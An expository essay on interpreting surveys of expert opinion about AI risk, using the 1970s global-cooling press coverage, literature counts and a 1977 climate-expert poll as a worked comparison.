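# Measuring what experts think about AI risk, apart from press coverage

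## What it means to ask what experts think

People who argue about AI risk, the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence, often appeal to what AI researchers believe. Two common claims are that half of AI researchers see a real chance of human extinction and that only 3% of them worry about it. The first is based on a 2022 poll, reported in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The second is based on a different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and 3% brought up existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

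The sentences are consistent, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but worries more about disinformation belongs to both the half and the other 97%.

To judge any claim about expert opinion, a reader has to know who answered, what proposition they were judging, when they answered, and how their answers were reduced to one figure.

No one licenses AI researchers or keeps a register of them, so anyone surveying them has to decide who counts as an expert. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) and invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. O'Donovan's team, at University College London (UCL), invited researchers with papers in an online repository, including social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from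 If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on extinction from AI, reports the 48% with its threshold and wording intact but calls the respondents "attendees" of two conferences. They had published there, which most people would take as a stronger sign of expertise than attending. The 48% is also a share of those who answered, so it applies to researchers in general only if those who didn't answer hold similar views.

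The proposition experts judge includes the event, the deadline and any condition attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from one wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey. In May and June 2026, the panel judged two events: an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert thought the incident was more likely than not by 2050, but gave the catastrophe a 5% chance by then, even assuming rapid AI progress. A journalist could describe either forecast as the experts' view of an AI disaster.

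In a survey question, the stated assumptions matter as much as the event being forecast. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to answer them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one of his objections was that some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster under that assumption, and a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, puts the overall risk from them at 5%.

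A survey's date matters because expert opinion on AI can change quickly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 answers on when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In little more than a year, the year given even odds moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. O'Donovan's team collected its answers in June and July 2024 and published the paper in March 2026, so the 3% was about twenty months old when it came out.

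### Kinds of harm

"AI risk" covers harms that have little in common beyond the technology. Extinction means that no humans remain. Lasting loss of human control means that people survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. Mass death means that a very large number of people die but the survivors can rebuild. Everyday harms are the fraud, discrimination, leaks of private data, false news and lost jobs that AI systems cause, or soon could cause, in people's ordinary lives.

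Researchers divide these categories differently. ESPAI's most direct questions treat "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a single outcome. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the answers therefore don't show how much probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, though she sees some evidence that the fraction is low. When O'Donovan and colleagues sorted their free-text answers, they separated "existential risk" from "alignment and control" and from "disempowerment". Their 3% would probably be somewhat larger under ESPAI's broader definition.

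The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. A disaster that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would meet the first definition but not LEAP's.

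Lists of AI risks also differ in whether they sort by cause or by outcome. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts 24 risks, most of them causes or conditions such as "dangerous capabilities", "competitive dynamics" and "power centralization". Any of these might end in deaths, and the categories overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues point out. An extinction question specifies the outcome and usually leaves respondents to imagine how it would happen.

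"P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including people using AI as a weapon and systems escaping human control. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, at 10% to 20% for extinction; Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, at over 10% for extinction within a decade; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Because these estimates don't all refer to the same outcome or period, their average wouldn't be the probability of any particular event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven such estimates, from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

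### Possibility, probability and main worry

Whether a harm is possible, how probable it is, and whether it is a person's main worry are separate judgements, and an answer about one is poor evidence about the others.

Knowing that someone considers a harm possible tells us little about how likely they think it is. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which computational linguists agreed or disagreed that it was "plausible" for AI to cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could agree, as could someone who puts it at 60%, and two people who both put it at 2% could give different answers if only one of them considers 2% plausible.

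Asking for a probability clears that up, but it demands a precision that many respondents may not have. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided probabilities because they think such questions treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. Grace replies in the FAQ that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, so the rough guesses of well-informed people are worth having where no trustworthy model exists. Both positions seem reasonable because they concern different uses. The UCL question is a decent way to learn what is on researchers' minds, but not how likely they think extinction is.

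Asking respondents for their main worry makes them rank risks, so it doesn't show how many are concerned about each one. On a closed list of harms that AI could do, 77% of the UCL respondents ticked misinformation and fake news, and Tech Brew (2025) cited that figure in calling misinformation one of their "top concerns". When the same survey asked for the one thing that worried them most, about 9% named misinformation. That doesn't mean the other 91% expect AI to spread no falsehoods. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, makes the same kind of inference about extinction in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which completes its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey suggests that few researchers name existential risk first, but a good many could still be concerned about it.

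Rankings of top concerns can also differ from severity ratings within a single panel. Among the experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted, unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked eighth as a top concern and twentieth by severity. The study's design may explain some of that gap, since panel members rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The word "concern" is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues, who asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, say they cannot tell whether a high rating means that respondents thought a scenario likely, terrible, or both.

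Experts' views on what to do are also separate from their estimates of the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but gives no probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A person might support such positions whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

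### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten researchers each estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century, and their answers, from lowest to highest, are 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 12%, 25% and 90%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With ten answers, two are in the middle, and both are 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 150 divided by 10, or 15%. The share at or above a threshold is the percentage of people who gave at least that answer. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, so 40% of these researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. It is also true that 10% of them think extinction more likely than not and 20% give it no chance.

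Small changes in the answers move these summaries in different ways:

| Change to the ten answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| The 90% becomes 30% | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| The 10% becomes 9% | 5% | 14.9% | 30% |
| Both 5% answers become 8% | 8% | 15.6% | 40% |

One very worried person can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and even on whether it is "at least 10%" or "more than 10%". In the original ten, that change of wording lowers the share from 40% to 30%, because one person said exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the same ESPAI results as "at least 10%" in one passage and "greater than 10%" in another, a mistake that matters more than it appears to if many respondents choose round numbers.

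A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or higher, and at least half put it at 5% or lower. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found this misreading common enough to warn against it, and added that the mistaken version would be much less alarming than the true one. The median is also not a belief that the group shares, since only two of the ten invented researchers think the risk is 5%.

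Confusing the median with the mean also misleads readers. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" in the 2023 ESPAI was 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years, but 5% was the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for the same survey and period.

### Three instruments, and the press

Researchers have three main ways to find out what experts think. In literature coding, they use fixed rules to sort published papers by the position each takes on a claim, then count them. This misses opinions that experts hold but never had reason to publish. In an expert survey, researchers put the same questions to many members of an expert population. A survey can ask thousands of people directly, but most give each question little time, and many of those invited never reply. In structured elicitation, researchers follow a set procedure to get probabilities from a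 chosen panel, often with reasons, feedback and a chance to revise. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study, for instance, gave ratings and reasons over three rounds, and could read one another's responses and change their own.

Most people learn the results through the press, which picks out one number, shortens the wording around it and adds a tone. Scientific American found that headlines on the 2023 ESPAI all said much the same thing, that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. These headlines changed "respondents" to "researchers", left out severe disempowerment, and presented a median as a common belief. Reporters also choose whose opinions to quote, so a few well-known people's probabilities can stand in for the views of a field that nobody in the story has polled. The same number can also mean different things to different people. According to Axios,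 a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while outside readers take it as a safety warning of the kind that would ground an aircraft. Climate science had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the press ran stories about a coming ice age while most climate papers that took a side pointed to warming.

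## The 1970s cooling stories and the papers of the time

People who cite the ice-age coverage of the 1970s usually mean two short magazine articles. TIME's *Another Ice Age?* (1974) opened with droughts, floods and odd winters around the world, and suggested that they might be "the harbinger of another ice age". Newsweek's *The Cooling World* (1975) was a single page by the magazine's science editor, Peter Gwynne, who wrote that the Earth seemed to be cooling and that food production could start to fall within about ten years.

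TIME named four scientists. George Kukla, a climatologist at Columbia University, had found with his wife Helena that snow and ice cover in the Northern Hemisphere jumped by 12% in 1971 and stayed high. Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin thought that dust and smoke from farming and fuel burning might be blocking sunlight. Kenneth Hare of the University of Toronto feared for the food supply if bad harvests came several years running. Donald Gilman, who ran long-range prediction at the National Weather Service, thought the cooling might be temporary. He was the only one of the four whose view of where temperatures were heading TIME reported. The magazine attributed the ice-age warning to unnamed "climatological Cassandras".

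Newsweek also named four scientists. Murray Mitchell of NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, had measured a half-degree temperature drop in the Northern Hemisphere between 1945 and 1968. Kukla was cited again, on snow cover, and Bryson for saying that the cooling had taken the planet about a sixth of the way to ice-age temperatures. James McQuigg, also of NOAA, said that the world's food system had become more sensitive to weather. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) point out in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* that none of the four offered a projection.

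Gwynne wrote that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the cooling but were "almost unanimous" that it would reduce harvests for the rest of the century. Later writers have applied that agreement to the cooling itself. El-Hai (2017), in an essay for Longreads, says Gwynne reported near-unanimity that the planet was getting colder. May (2020), a critic of mainstream climate science, writes that the press of the time reported a consensus that the cooling would continue. May's reading has some basis, since a trend that hurts harvests until 2000 presumably has to last until 2000. But it is an inference, and Gwynne's statement that meteorologists disagreed about the extent of the cooling weakens it.

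Outside the two articles, these scientists held quite different views. Kukla did expect an ice age. In a 1972 paper he suggested that global temperature might drop by about 1°C over the next hundred years, but called the estimate somewhat speculative. According to May, he still expected a new glaciation when he died in 2014, perhaps 5,000 years away. He also told TIME, for a later story about a hard winter called *FORECAST*, that frostbite and snowed-in driveways were no reason to worry about an ice age. Bryson expected dust from human activity to cool the planet. Mitchell, who had discovered the cooling trend, doubted that dust could explain it, and by 1976 he had told National Geographic that carbon dioxide might be counteracting the cooling.

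Some of the popular books went much further. Lowell Ponte's *The Cooling* (1976) described billions of people dying by 2050. In its preface, Bryson warned that he could accept very few of its pages as accurate and balanced. Nigel Calder, a British science journalist, said in a 1974 television programme that a new ice age could in principle start the following summer. Other writers were alarmed about warming. *Hothouse Earth* (1975) described both polar ice caps melting, and the New York Times ran one headline in 1975 about major cooling ahead and another about a warming trend. Science Digest's "Brace yourself for another Ice Age" (1973) explained later in the article that an ice age "soon" could mean anything from two centuries to 2,000 years away.

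### Cooling, dust, carbon dioxide and ice ages

The stories drew on real findings from groups of researchers who had not yet combined their work. Peterson and colleagues trace the finding of a cooling trend to 1963, when Mitchell combined records from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s to about 1940 and then begun to cool. Papers of the period typically put the cooling at about 0.3°C. TIME printed 2.7°F (1.5°C), five times as much. By 1976 researchers had also noticed that the cooling was mostly in the Northern Hemisphere and that temperatures in the Southern Hemisphere were rising.

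Aerosols, the fine particles and droplets that people and volcanoes put into the air, were one possible cause of the cooling. Bryson argued for this at a symposium in 1968, using a graph that showed dust in the Caucasus rising along with Russian economic output. Mitchell, on the same panel, calculated that there was too little dust to account for the cooling, though he thought its effect might one day outweigh the warming from carbon dioxide.

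In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider used a climate model to compare the cooling from aerosols with the warming from carbon dioxide. They found that a fourfold increase in aerosols might be enough to trigger an ice age, and wrote that such an increase "cannot be ruled out as a possibility". Critics quickly found flaws, some of which the two men acknowledged. In 1975 Schneider and a new co-author showed that the model had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming. In 1978 James Hansen and colleagues tested another model against the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed, and they concluded that greenhouse warming had become stronger than aerosol cooling.

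The evidence on carbon dioxide had been building for longer. Charles David Keeling had been measuring the gas in the atmosphere since 1957 and found it rising steadily. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 that doubling it would warm the planet by about 2°C.

Ice ages were a separate subject. By the late 1970s, better dating of corals and seabed sediments had persuaded most specialists that slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt set the timing of the ice ages. Because these changes are predictable, James Hays and colleagues could project them forward in 1976, and they found a trend towards extensive northern glaciation over the next several thousand years. They stated explicitly that they had left out human effects such as fuel burning. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), later calculations put the next natural ice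 age tens of thousands of years from now.

Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, said in Inside Science's *My 1975 ‘Cooling World’ Story Doesn’t Make Today’s Climate Scientists Wrong* (2014) that the magazine articles had mixed together the temperature record, aerosol pollution and orbital cycles. A journalist could fairly call all three evidence of cooling. But the temperature record covered the past, the aerosol result depended on how much pollution people would emit, and the orbital forecast covered millennia. Someone could accept all three findings and still expect 2000 to be warmer than 1975.

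### Counting 71 papers

Fleck and Connolley (2008) complained that the argument over what scientists had believed in the 1970s relied on competing anecdotes. With Thomas Peterson of NOAA, they coded the scientific literature instead. They knew of a small poll of climate experts begun in 1977, but thought an opinion survey could not capture the full state of the science.

They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal Nature and JSTOR for "global temperature", "global warming", "global cooling" and various less direct terms. They also followed references in the papers they found and in histories of the field, which made the search more complete but, as they acknowledged, impossible to reproduce fully by electronic means. They covered 1965 to 1979 and kept papers that projected climate change over decades to a century or discussed an influence on climate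 that matters over such a period. They excluded conference proceedings and papers about influences that nobody had a clear reason to expect soon, such as more volcanic eruptions or large fleets of supersonic aircraft. They included a few prestigious reports that may not have been peer reviewed.

Most of the papers made no explicit forecast. Because scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide and human aerosols were both increasing, Peterson and colleagues coded a paper as "warming" if it estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and as "cooling" if it estimated the cooling from human aerosols. They coded a paper as "neutral" if it projected no change, discussed both influences without indicating which would be stronger, or said that too little was known to predict.

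That rule is reasonable, but it makes the count a weaker measure of opinion. A modeller could calculate the effect of carbon dioxide without having a view on whether aerosols would cancel it, and the paper would still be counted under "warming". The count therefore partly measures what climate scientists were working on.

| Category | Papers | Share of all | Share without neutral | Citations to 1983 | Share of all | Share without neutral |
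|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 10% | 14% | 325 | 12% | 14% |
| Neutral | 20 | 28% | – | 424 | 15% | – |
| Warming | 44 | 62% | 86% | 2,043 | 73% | 86% |

Peterson and colleagues counted citations to see which papers had dominated the thinking of the day. Cooling and warming papers both averaged about 46 citations, so the split without neutral papers is 14% cooling to 86% warming whether one counts papers or citations. Scientists cited neutral papers less than half as often. They can also cite a paper without endorsing it. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper accounts for 144 of the 325 cooling citations, and some of the scientists who cited it were presumably correcting it.

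### The critics' longer lists

Critics think seven cooling papers is far too few. Richard (2020), in *Massive Cover-up Exposed*, lists 285 papers from the 1960s to the 1980s that he reads as not supporting a consensus on warming from carbon dioxide, 220 of them from 1965 to 1979. He argues that the worry of the 1970s was mainly about cooling that had already happened and its damage to harvests, so a paper that documented this cooling should count even if it made no forecast. He also includes papers whose authors doubted that carbon dioxide had much effect. His 220 papers make up 83% of the combined total when added to the 44 warming papers.

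This is an answer to a different question, because a scientist could document past cooling and still expect warming, and one who distrusted all climate models might have made no forecast. Richard put 129 of his 285 papers outside his own heading for cooling since 1940 and forecasts of more. Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, notes that Richard added no warming or neutral papers to the 2008 list, which suggests that he wasn't looking for them. If so, the 83% compares the results of one man's search for cooling papers with those of other people's search for papers of all kinds.

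Kirtley also read some of the entries. One is about armadillos retreating south after some cold winters and makes no forecast. In the title of another, from 1974, Hurd Willett asks whether recent climate changes portend an imminent ice age, and his answer is "an emphatic NO". Kirtley concedes that Peterson and colleagues may have missed one genuine cooling paper, Kukla's from 1972.

McFarlane (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth*, makes a much better case. He removed many of Richard's papers as irrelevant, kept only those from 1965–1979, merged the rest with the 2008 list and added two papers of his own. He then coded each paper by whether its authors expected cooling or warming to continue or begin. Of 190 papers, he coded 86 as cooling, 58 as neutral and 46 as warming. Excluding the neutral papers, 65% were coded as cooling, and 85% of those from 1968 to 1976 were.

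McFarlane's strongest evidence comes from Quaternary Research, a journal that covers the ice ages. Peterson and colleagues had one paper from it, and McFarlane found another 19, of which he coded 15 as cooling. The gap is substantial, but the search terms may explain part of it, since someone writing about glacial cycles had no particular reason to use the phrase "global cooling". Because the 2008 search also followed references, an outsider can't rule out that one warming paper led to the next. McFarlane suspects that the team concentrated on finding warming papers. But in Science News' *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was*, Peterson said the result surprised them because they had heard the cooling story so often that they misremembered the period. This suggests they didn't set out to favor warming papers, though the search could still have been lopsided unintentionally.

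McFarlane's own list has the same weakness, but worse, and his tables show how much it matters. He disagreed with the 2008 coding of 13 of the 71 papers. If all his changes are right, those 71 papers become 14 cooling, 20 neutral and 37 warming, so warming still leads by more than two to one. The reversal comes entirely from the 119 papers he added, which work out at 72 cooling, 38 neutral and 9 warming. All but two came from the collection Richard had put together to show that scientists did not agree on warming. McFarlane replies that the papers are almost all peer-reviewed and therefore valid. They may well be, but his totals can't show the balance of the literature unless somebody looks equally hard for missing warming papers.

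He also relaxed two of the rules. He counted papers on aerosols from a future fleet of supersonic aircraft, which several authors in the 1970s assumed would number 500 but which nobody built. And he set no limit on how far ahead a paper could look. The 30 papers on his list that raise the possibility of a new ice age or a return of the "Little Ice Age" give dates ranging from a few decades to several millennia away.

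People can reasonably disagree about how to code a single paper. Peterson and colleagues classified George Benton's two-page 1970 article as "warming", Richard as "cooling" and McFarlane as "neutral". Benton reported that the Earth had cooled since 1940, calculated that carbon dioxide would warm it by about 0.6°C by 2000 if the trend continued, and thought that volcanoes probably mattered more than human pollution. Each classification is supported by a sentence in the article, but "cooling" is hard to defend after reading the whole article.

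### Two claims about consensus

A consensus exists when a large majority of a defined group of experts agrees on a defined claim. Saying there was a consensus on warming is therefore much stronger than saying there was no consensus on cooling, a fairly weak statement that is true if scientists were split, undecided or mostly expecting warming. The table compares both statements with four versions of the count. The 1965–1974 row uses the 2008 list only through 1974, the last full year before the Newsweek article.

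| Papers counted | Cooling | Neutral | Warming | Cooling, share of all | Warming, share of all | Warming, share without neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues, 1965–1979 | 7 | 20 | 44 | 10% | 62% | 86% |
| Same list, 1965–1974 only | 5 | 10 | 13 | 18% | 46% | 72% |
| Same list, with McFarlane's coding | 14 | 20 | 37 | 20% | 52% | 73% |
| McFarlane's full list | 86 | 58 | 46 | 45% | 24% | 35% |

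Even on McFarlane's list, papers predicting cooling make up less than half of the total when the neutral papers are counted. A reader finds a cooling consensus only by accepting that list and also dropping the neutral papers. McFarlane and May defend dropping them by pointing out that a well-known 2013 count of papers on global warming did the same. Whether or not that was right there, it seems a mistake here, because a scientist in 1974 who weighed aerosols against carbon dioxide and concluded that nobody could tell which would have the larger effect had taken a position. Leaving such scientists out makes the field look more settled than it was.

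The same reasoning counts against a warming consensus. Warming papers make up 86% of the total only if the neutral papers are left out. With those included, the share is 62%, and up to the end of 1974 it is 13 papers out of 28. Peterson and colleagues claimed only that there was no consensus on cooling and that warming dominated the literature, and Kirtley, defending them, adds that "an emphasis is not a consensus". The American Institute of Physics' history gives a different order, with more authors making no prediction than forecasting warming. The coding rule for carbon dioxide papers could explain the difference. If coders had required an explicit forecast, many of the 44 warming papers would presumably have been coded as neutral, which would weaken the claim about warming but not the one about cooling.

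The papers shifted towards warming late in the decade. From 1975 to 1979 the 2008 list has 31 warming papers out of 43, and McFarlane also has warming papers slightly ahead from 1977. In 1979 a National Research Council panel under the climate modeller Jule Charney estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, and did not mention cooling. It is defensible to say that agreement on warming was growing by 1979, but "undecided" better describes 1974, when TIME ran its story.

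Richard also cites testimony from closer to the time. Stewart and Glantz wrote in 1985 that "one could effectively argue" that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was of a coming ice age. Richard quotes the passage in full but drops the hedge when he summarises it, and Stewart and Glantz's evidence included the popular press. A study convened by the National Academy of Sciences in 1974 found "a finite probability" of serious worldwide cooling within a hundred years. That may have been a sensible view in 1974, even for someone who thought warming more likely. But a count of papers by predicted direction has no category for that view, and many experts on AI risk similarly think a bad outcome is possible and perhaps unlikely.

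### What Gwynne and Hanson made of it

Politicians and broadcasters have quoted Gwynne's page against climate science for decades. In an interview for Scientific American's *How the "Global Cooling" Story Came to Be*, he stood by it as accurate at the time. He said he had described what one group in one niche of climatology thought, though Newsweek's style might have "pushed the envelope" more than he would have liked. He was more critical of himself in his essay for Inside Science, where he accepted that he hadn't told the full story. He had linked the cooling to tornadoes without scientific justification, and his forecast about food production had "scant research" behind it. The article had called meteorologists "almost unanimous" about that forecast, so its nearest thing to a consensus was also one of its weakest parts.

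The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson in *Academic Overconfidence*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He cited a 1986 study by Henrion and Fischhoff, which checked 306 published estimates of particle properties, each with a range that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The value fell outside the range in 7% of cases. In seven other sets of estimates, the median failure rate was 14%. Hanson's "dramatic example with policy implications" was Schneider, whose 1971 paper with Rasool the New York Times reported as a warning of a coming ice age. Hanson quoted New Scientist, which asked why anyone should believe climatologists now if they were so wrong then, and answered that the later consensus rests on far more research. Hanson found this "too pat". He argued that academics tend to claim more than their data support, so people should be somewhat less confident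 in global warming than academics suggest, without concluding that it is false.

The 1971 paper doesn't fit the charge of overconfidence very well. It made a conditional claim, that aerosols might trigger an ice age if they quadrupled, and said that a quadrupling could not be ruled out. It did get the size of the effects wrong, which supports Hanson's advice to distrust the precision of a new result. But Schneider and his co-author helped to correct the error within a few years, and by 1976 Schneider had published a book, *The Genesis Strategy*, that urged governments to prepare for climate shifts without predicting either warming or cooling. The charge doesn't fit the field very well either. Peterson and colleagues judge that, of the 71 papers in their review, only two got the direction of the effect they studied wrong, and one of those two had predicted warming.

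A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised another possibility, that published estimates look overconfident because journals favour surprising ones. Hanson answered that in this kind of physics almost every study gets published. The answer works less well for Schneider, because newspapers report only some studies. Of the climate papers published in 1971, the public heard about the one that raised the possibility of an ice age.

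Anyone who had read the journals at the time would have got a better picture. The 2008 list includes six warming papers, three cooling papers and one neutral paper published by the end of 1971. Ten papers is not many, a reader in 1971 had no electronic archive to search, and someone who started with the ice-age specialists would have come across more talk of cooling. A reader would therefore have found a young field in which several groups disagreed and Schneider's result was one of a handful, but would not have learned that warming was on its way.

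## A 1977 poll of climate experts and its flaws

Before Peterson and colleagues counted papers, the National Defense University (NDU), a US military college in Washington, had polled climate experts directly. In the fall of 1976, it began a study of how the climate might change by 2000 and how that would affect harvests. Grain had been scarce and expensive since 1972, and the press was blaming the weather. Johnson (1983), in *The World Grain Economy and Climate Change to the Year 2000*, the last of the study's reports, cites a 1974 Fortune article that linked droughts and floods to global cooling and warned of "massive tragedies". No climate theory of the time could give officials a reliable forecast, and they didn't want to postpone decisions until one could, so the staff decided to poll experts. The NDU published the results in 1978 as *Climate change to the year 2000*.

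*Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985), by two critics, Stewart and Glantz, gives the most careful account of the method. The staff picked 28 people for their competence and diverse views and mailed them questionnaires. Twenty-four replied, 21 of them with numbers, and 19 answered the question on global temperature. Some scientists had refused to take part because, according to Johnson, they worried that such probabilities would not be scientifically respectable or would be misused. Peterson and colleagues call the 24 "eminent climatologists", but Stewart and Glantz point out that most of the panel had not trained in climatology. The date is also a little uncertain, since Peterson and colleagues put the poll in 1977, after a severe winter in the eastern United States, while Johnson dates the questionnaire to 1976.

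### Three lines on a graph

The temperature question mattered most, because the staff built all their climate scenarios on it. Each panelist received Murray Mitchell's graph of average temperatures between the equator and 80° north since the late 19th century. The measured curve stopped in the late 1960s, and the panelist had to extend it to 2000 with three lines. Temperatures were to have a one in ten chance of falling below the lowest line, an even chance of being above or below the middle line, and a one in ten chance of rising above the highest.

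The staff then turned each person's three answers for 2000 into a probability distribution by joining the points with straight lines. They weighted these distributions by expertise, using the average of each panelist's self-rating and the ratings from their peers. An "expert" got a weight of 4, someone "quite familiar" with the subject 2, someone "familiar" 1, and anyone less familiar 0. The weighted average gave one curve for the whole panel, which the staff divided into five categories. The changes in the table are relative to the average for 1965–1969. The last column, which is not in the NDU study, shows each probability divided by the width of its category.

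| Category | Change by 2000 | Probability | Panelists | Probability per 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cooling | 0.3 to 1.2°C colder | 10% | 1 | 1% |
| Moderate cooling | 0.05 to 0.3°C colder | 25% | 3 | 10% |
| Same as last 30 years | 0.05°C colder to 0.25°C warmer | 30% | 10 | 10% |
| Moderate warming | 0.25 to 0.6°C warmer | 25% | 4 | 7% |
| Large warming | 0.6 to 1.8°C warmer | 10% | 1 | 1% |

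The staff chose the category boundaries to make the probabilities symmetric, so the panel's answers determined where the boundaries fell, not the probabilities that look like its findings. "Same as last 30 years" was the most likely category partly because it covered a wider temperature range than "moderate cooling", though the two were equally likely per degree.

The symmetry also hides a lean towards warming, because a drop of 0.1°C counts as moderate cooling while a rise of 0.2°C counts as no change. If the probability is spread evenly within each category, the panel gave about a 60% chance of some warming, and its median forecast was a rise of about 0.1°C.

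### No change, or a slight warming

The NDU staff wrote that the most likely outcome was "a climate resembling the average for the past thirty years". Peterson and colleagues quote the same report's statement that the experts "tended to anticipate a slight global warming rather than a cooling".

Both summaries are defensible. The late 1960s were probably a little cooler than the thirty-year average, so a return to that average would be a slight warming. Johnson states that the "same" scenario was a slight warming. But the economists working on the last stage of the study needed a baseline with no climate change. Since the "same" scenario had almost no effect on crops, they assigned its 30% probability to the baseline. By 1983, the probability of a slight warming was being presented as the probability of no warming, and a reader who started with Johnson's diagram would think the panel had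 considered "no change" most likely.

The NDU staff chose a reassuring summary, reporting as their "salient finding" that catastrophic change by 2000 was unlikely. Someone worried about cooling could instead have reported that four of the 19 experts expected it, and someone worried about warming could have reported that the panel saw more than one chance in three of a rise of at least 0.25°C. Johnson concluded that the United States could plan its food policy "without great concern" about climate for the rest of the century, though he added that this view could be wrong. The Global 2000 report, which the US government prepared for President Carter, used the poll extensively, and the State Department sent more than 5,000 copies of that report to other governments.

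In NASA's global record, which Schmidt, Ruedy and colleagues compiled as *Global Annual Temperature Anomalies (Land + Ocean)*, 2000 was 0.4 to 0.5°C warmer than the 1965–1969 average, which counts as moderate warming. But the panel's question left out the Southern Hemisphere, and *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)*, from NASA GISS, reports more warming in the north than in the south, and more over land than over ocean. The figure for the panel's band should therefore be higher, perhaps reaching the 0.6°C where "large warming" starts. The year 2000 was also a La Niña year, cooler than the trend around it. Johnson gives the base period as 1970–1975 instead of 1965–1969, but that makes little difference.

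So the year 2000 fell in "moderate warming", or possibly just inside "large". Five of the 19 panelists were in those two categories. The summary that Peterson and colleagues chose was closer to the outcome than the one the NDU staff preferred, though a reader of either wouldn't expect a rise of nearly half a degree. This doesn't discredit the poll, because the panel had given the two warming categories a combined 35% chance, and events that likely happen often. One outcome can't show whether the probabilities were good, which is why the criticisms of the method matter.

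### Faults that made the answers too narrow

Stewart and Glantz begin with the type of question. The panel answered a fixed-probability question, in which the designers supply the probability and the respondent gives the temperature. In a fixed-value question, the designers name a temperature, say half a degree above the late 1960s, and the respondent gives the chance of exceeding it. Although both types in principle describe the same beliefs, they often produce different answers. Later surveys of AI researchers have used both.

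Stewart and Glantz cite an experiment by Seaver and colleagues (1978) in which people were less overconfident when they answered fixed-value questions. Tversky and Kahneman had reported a similar result in 1974. Overconfidence here means giving ranges that are too narrow. The true temperature should fall outside a panelist's outer lines about one time in five, but it will fall outside more often if the panelist is overconfident.

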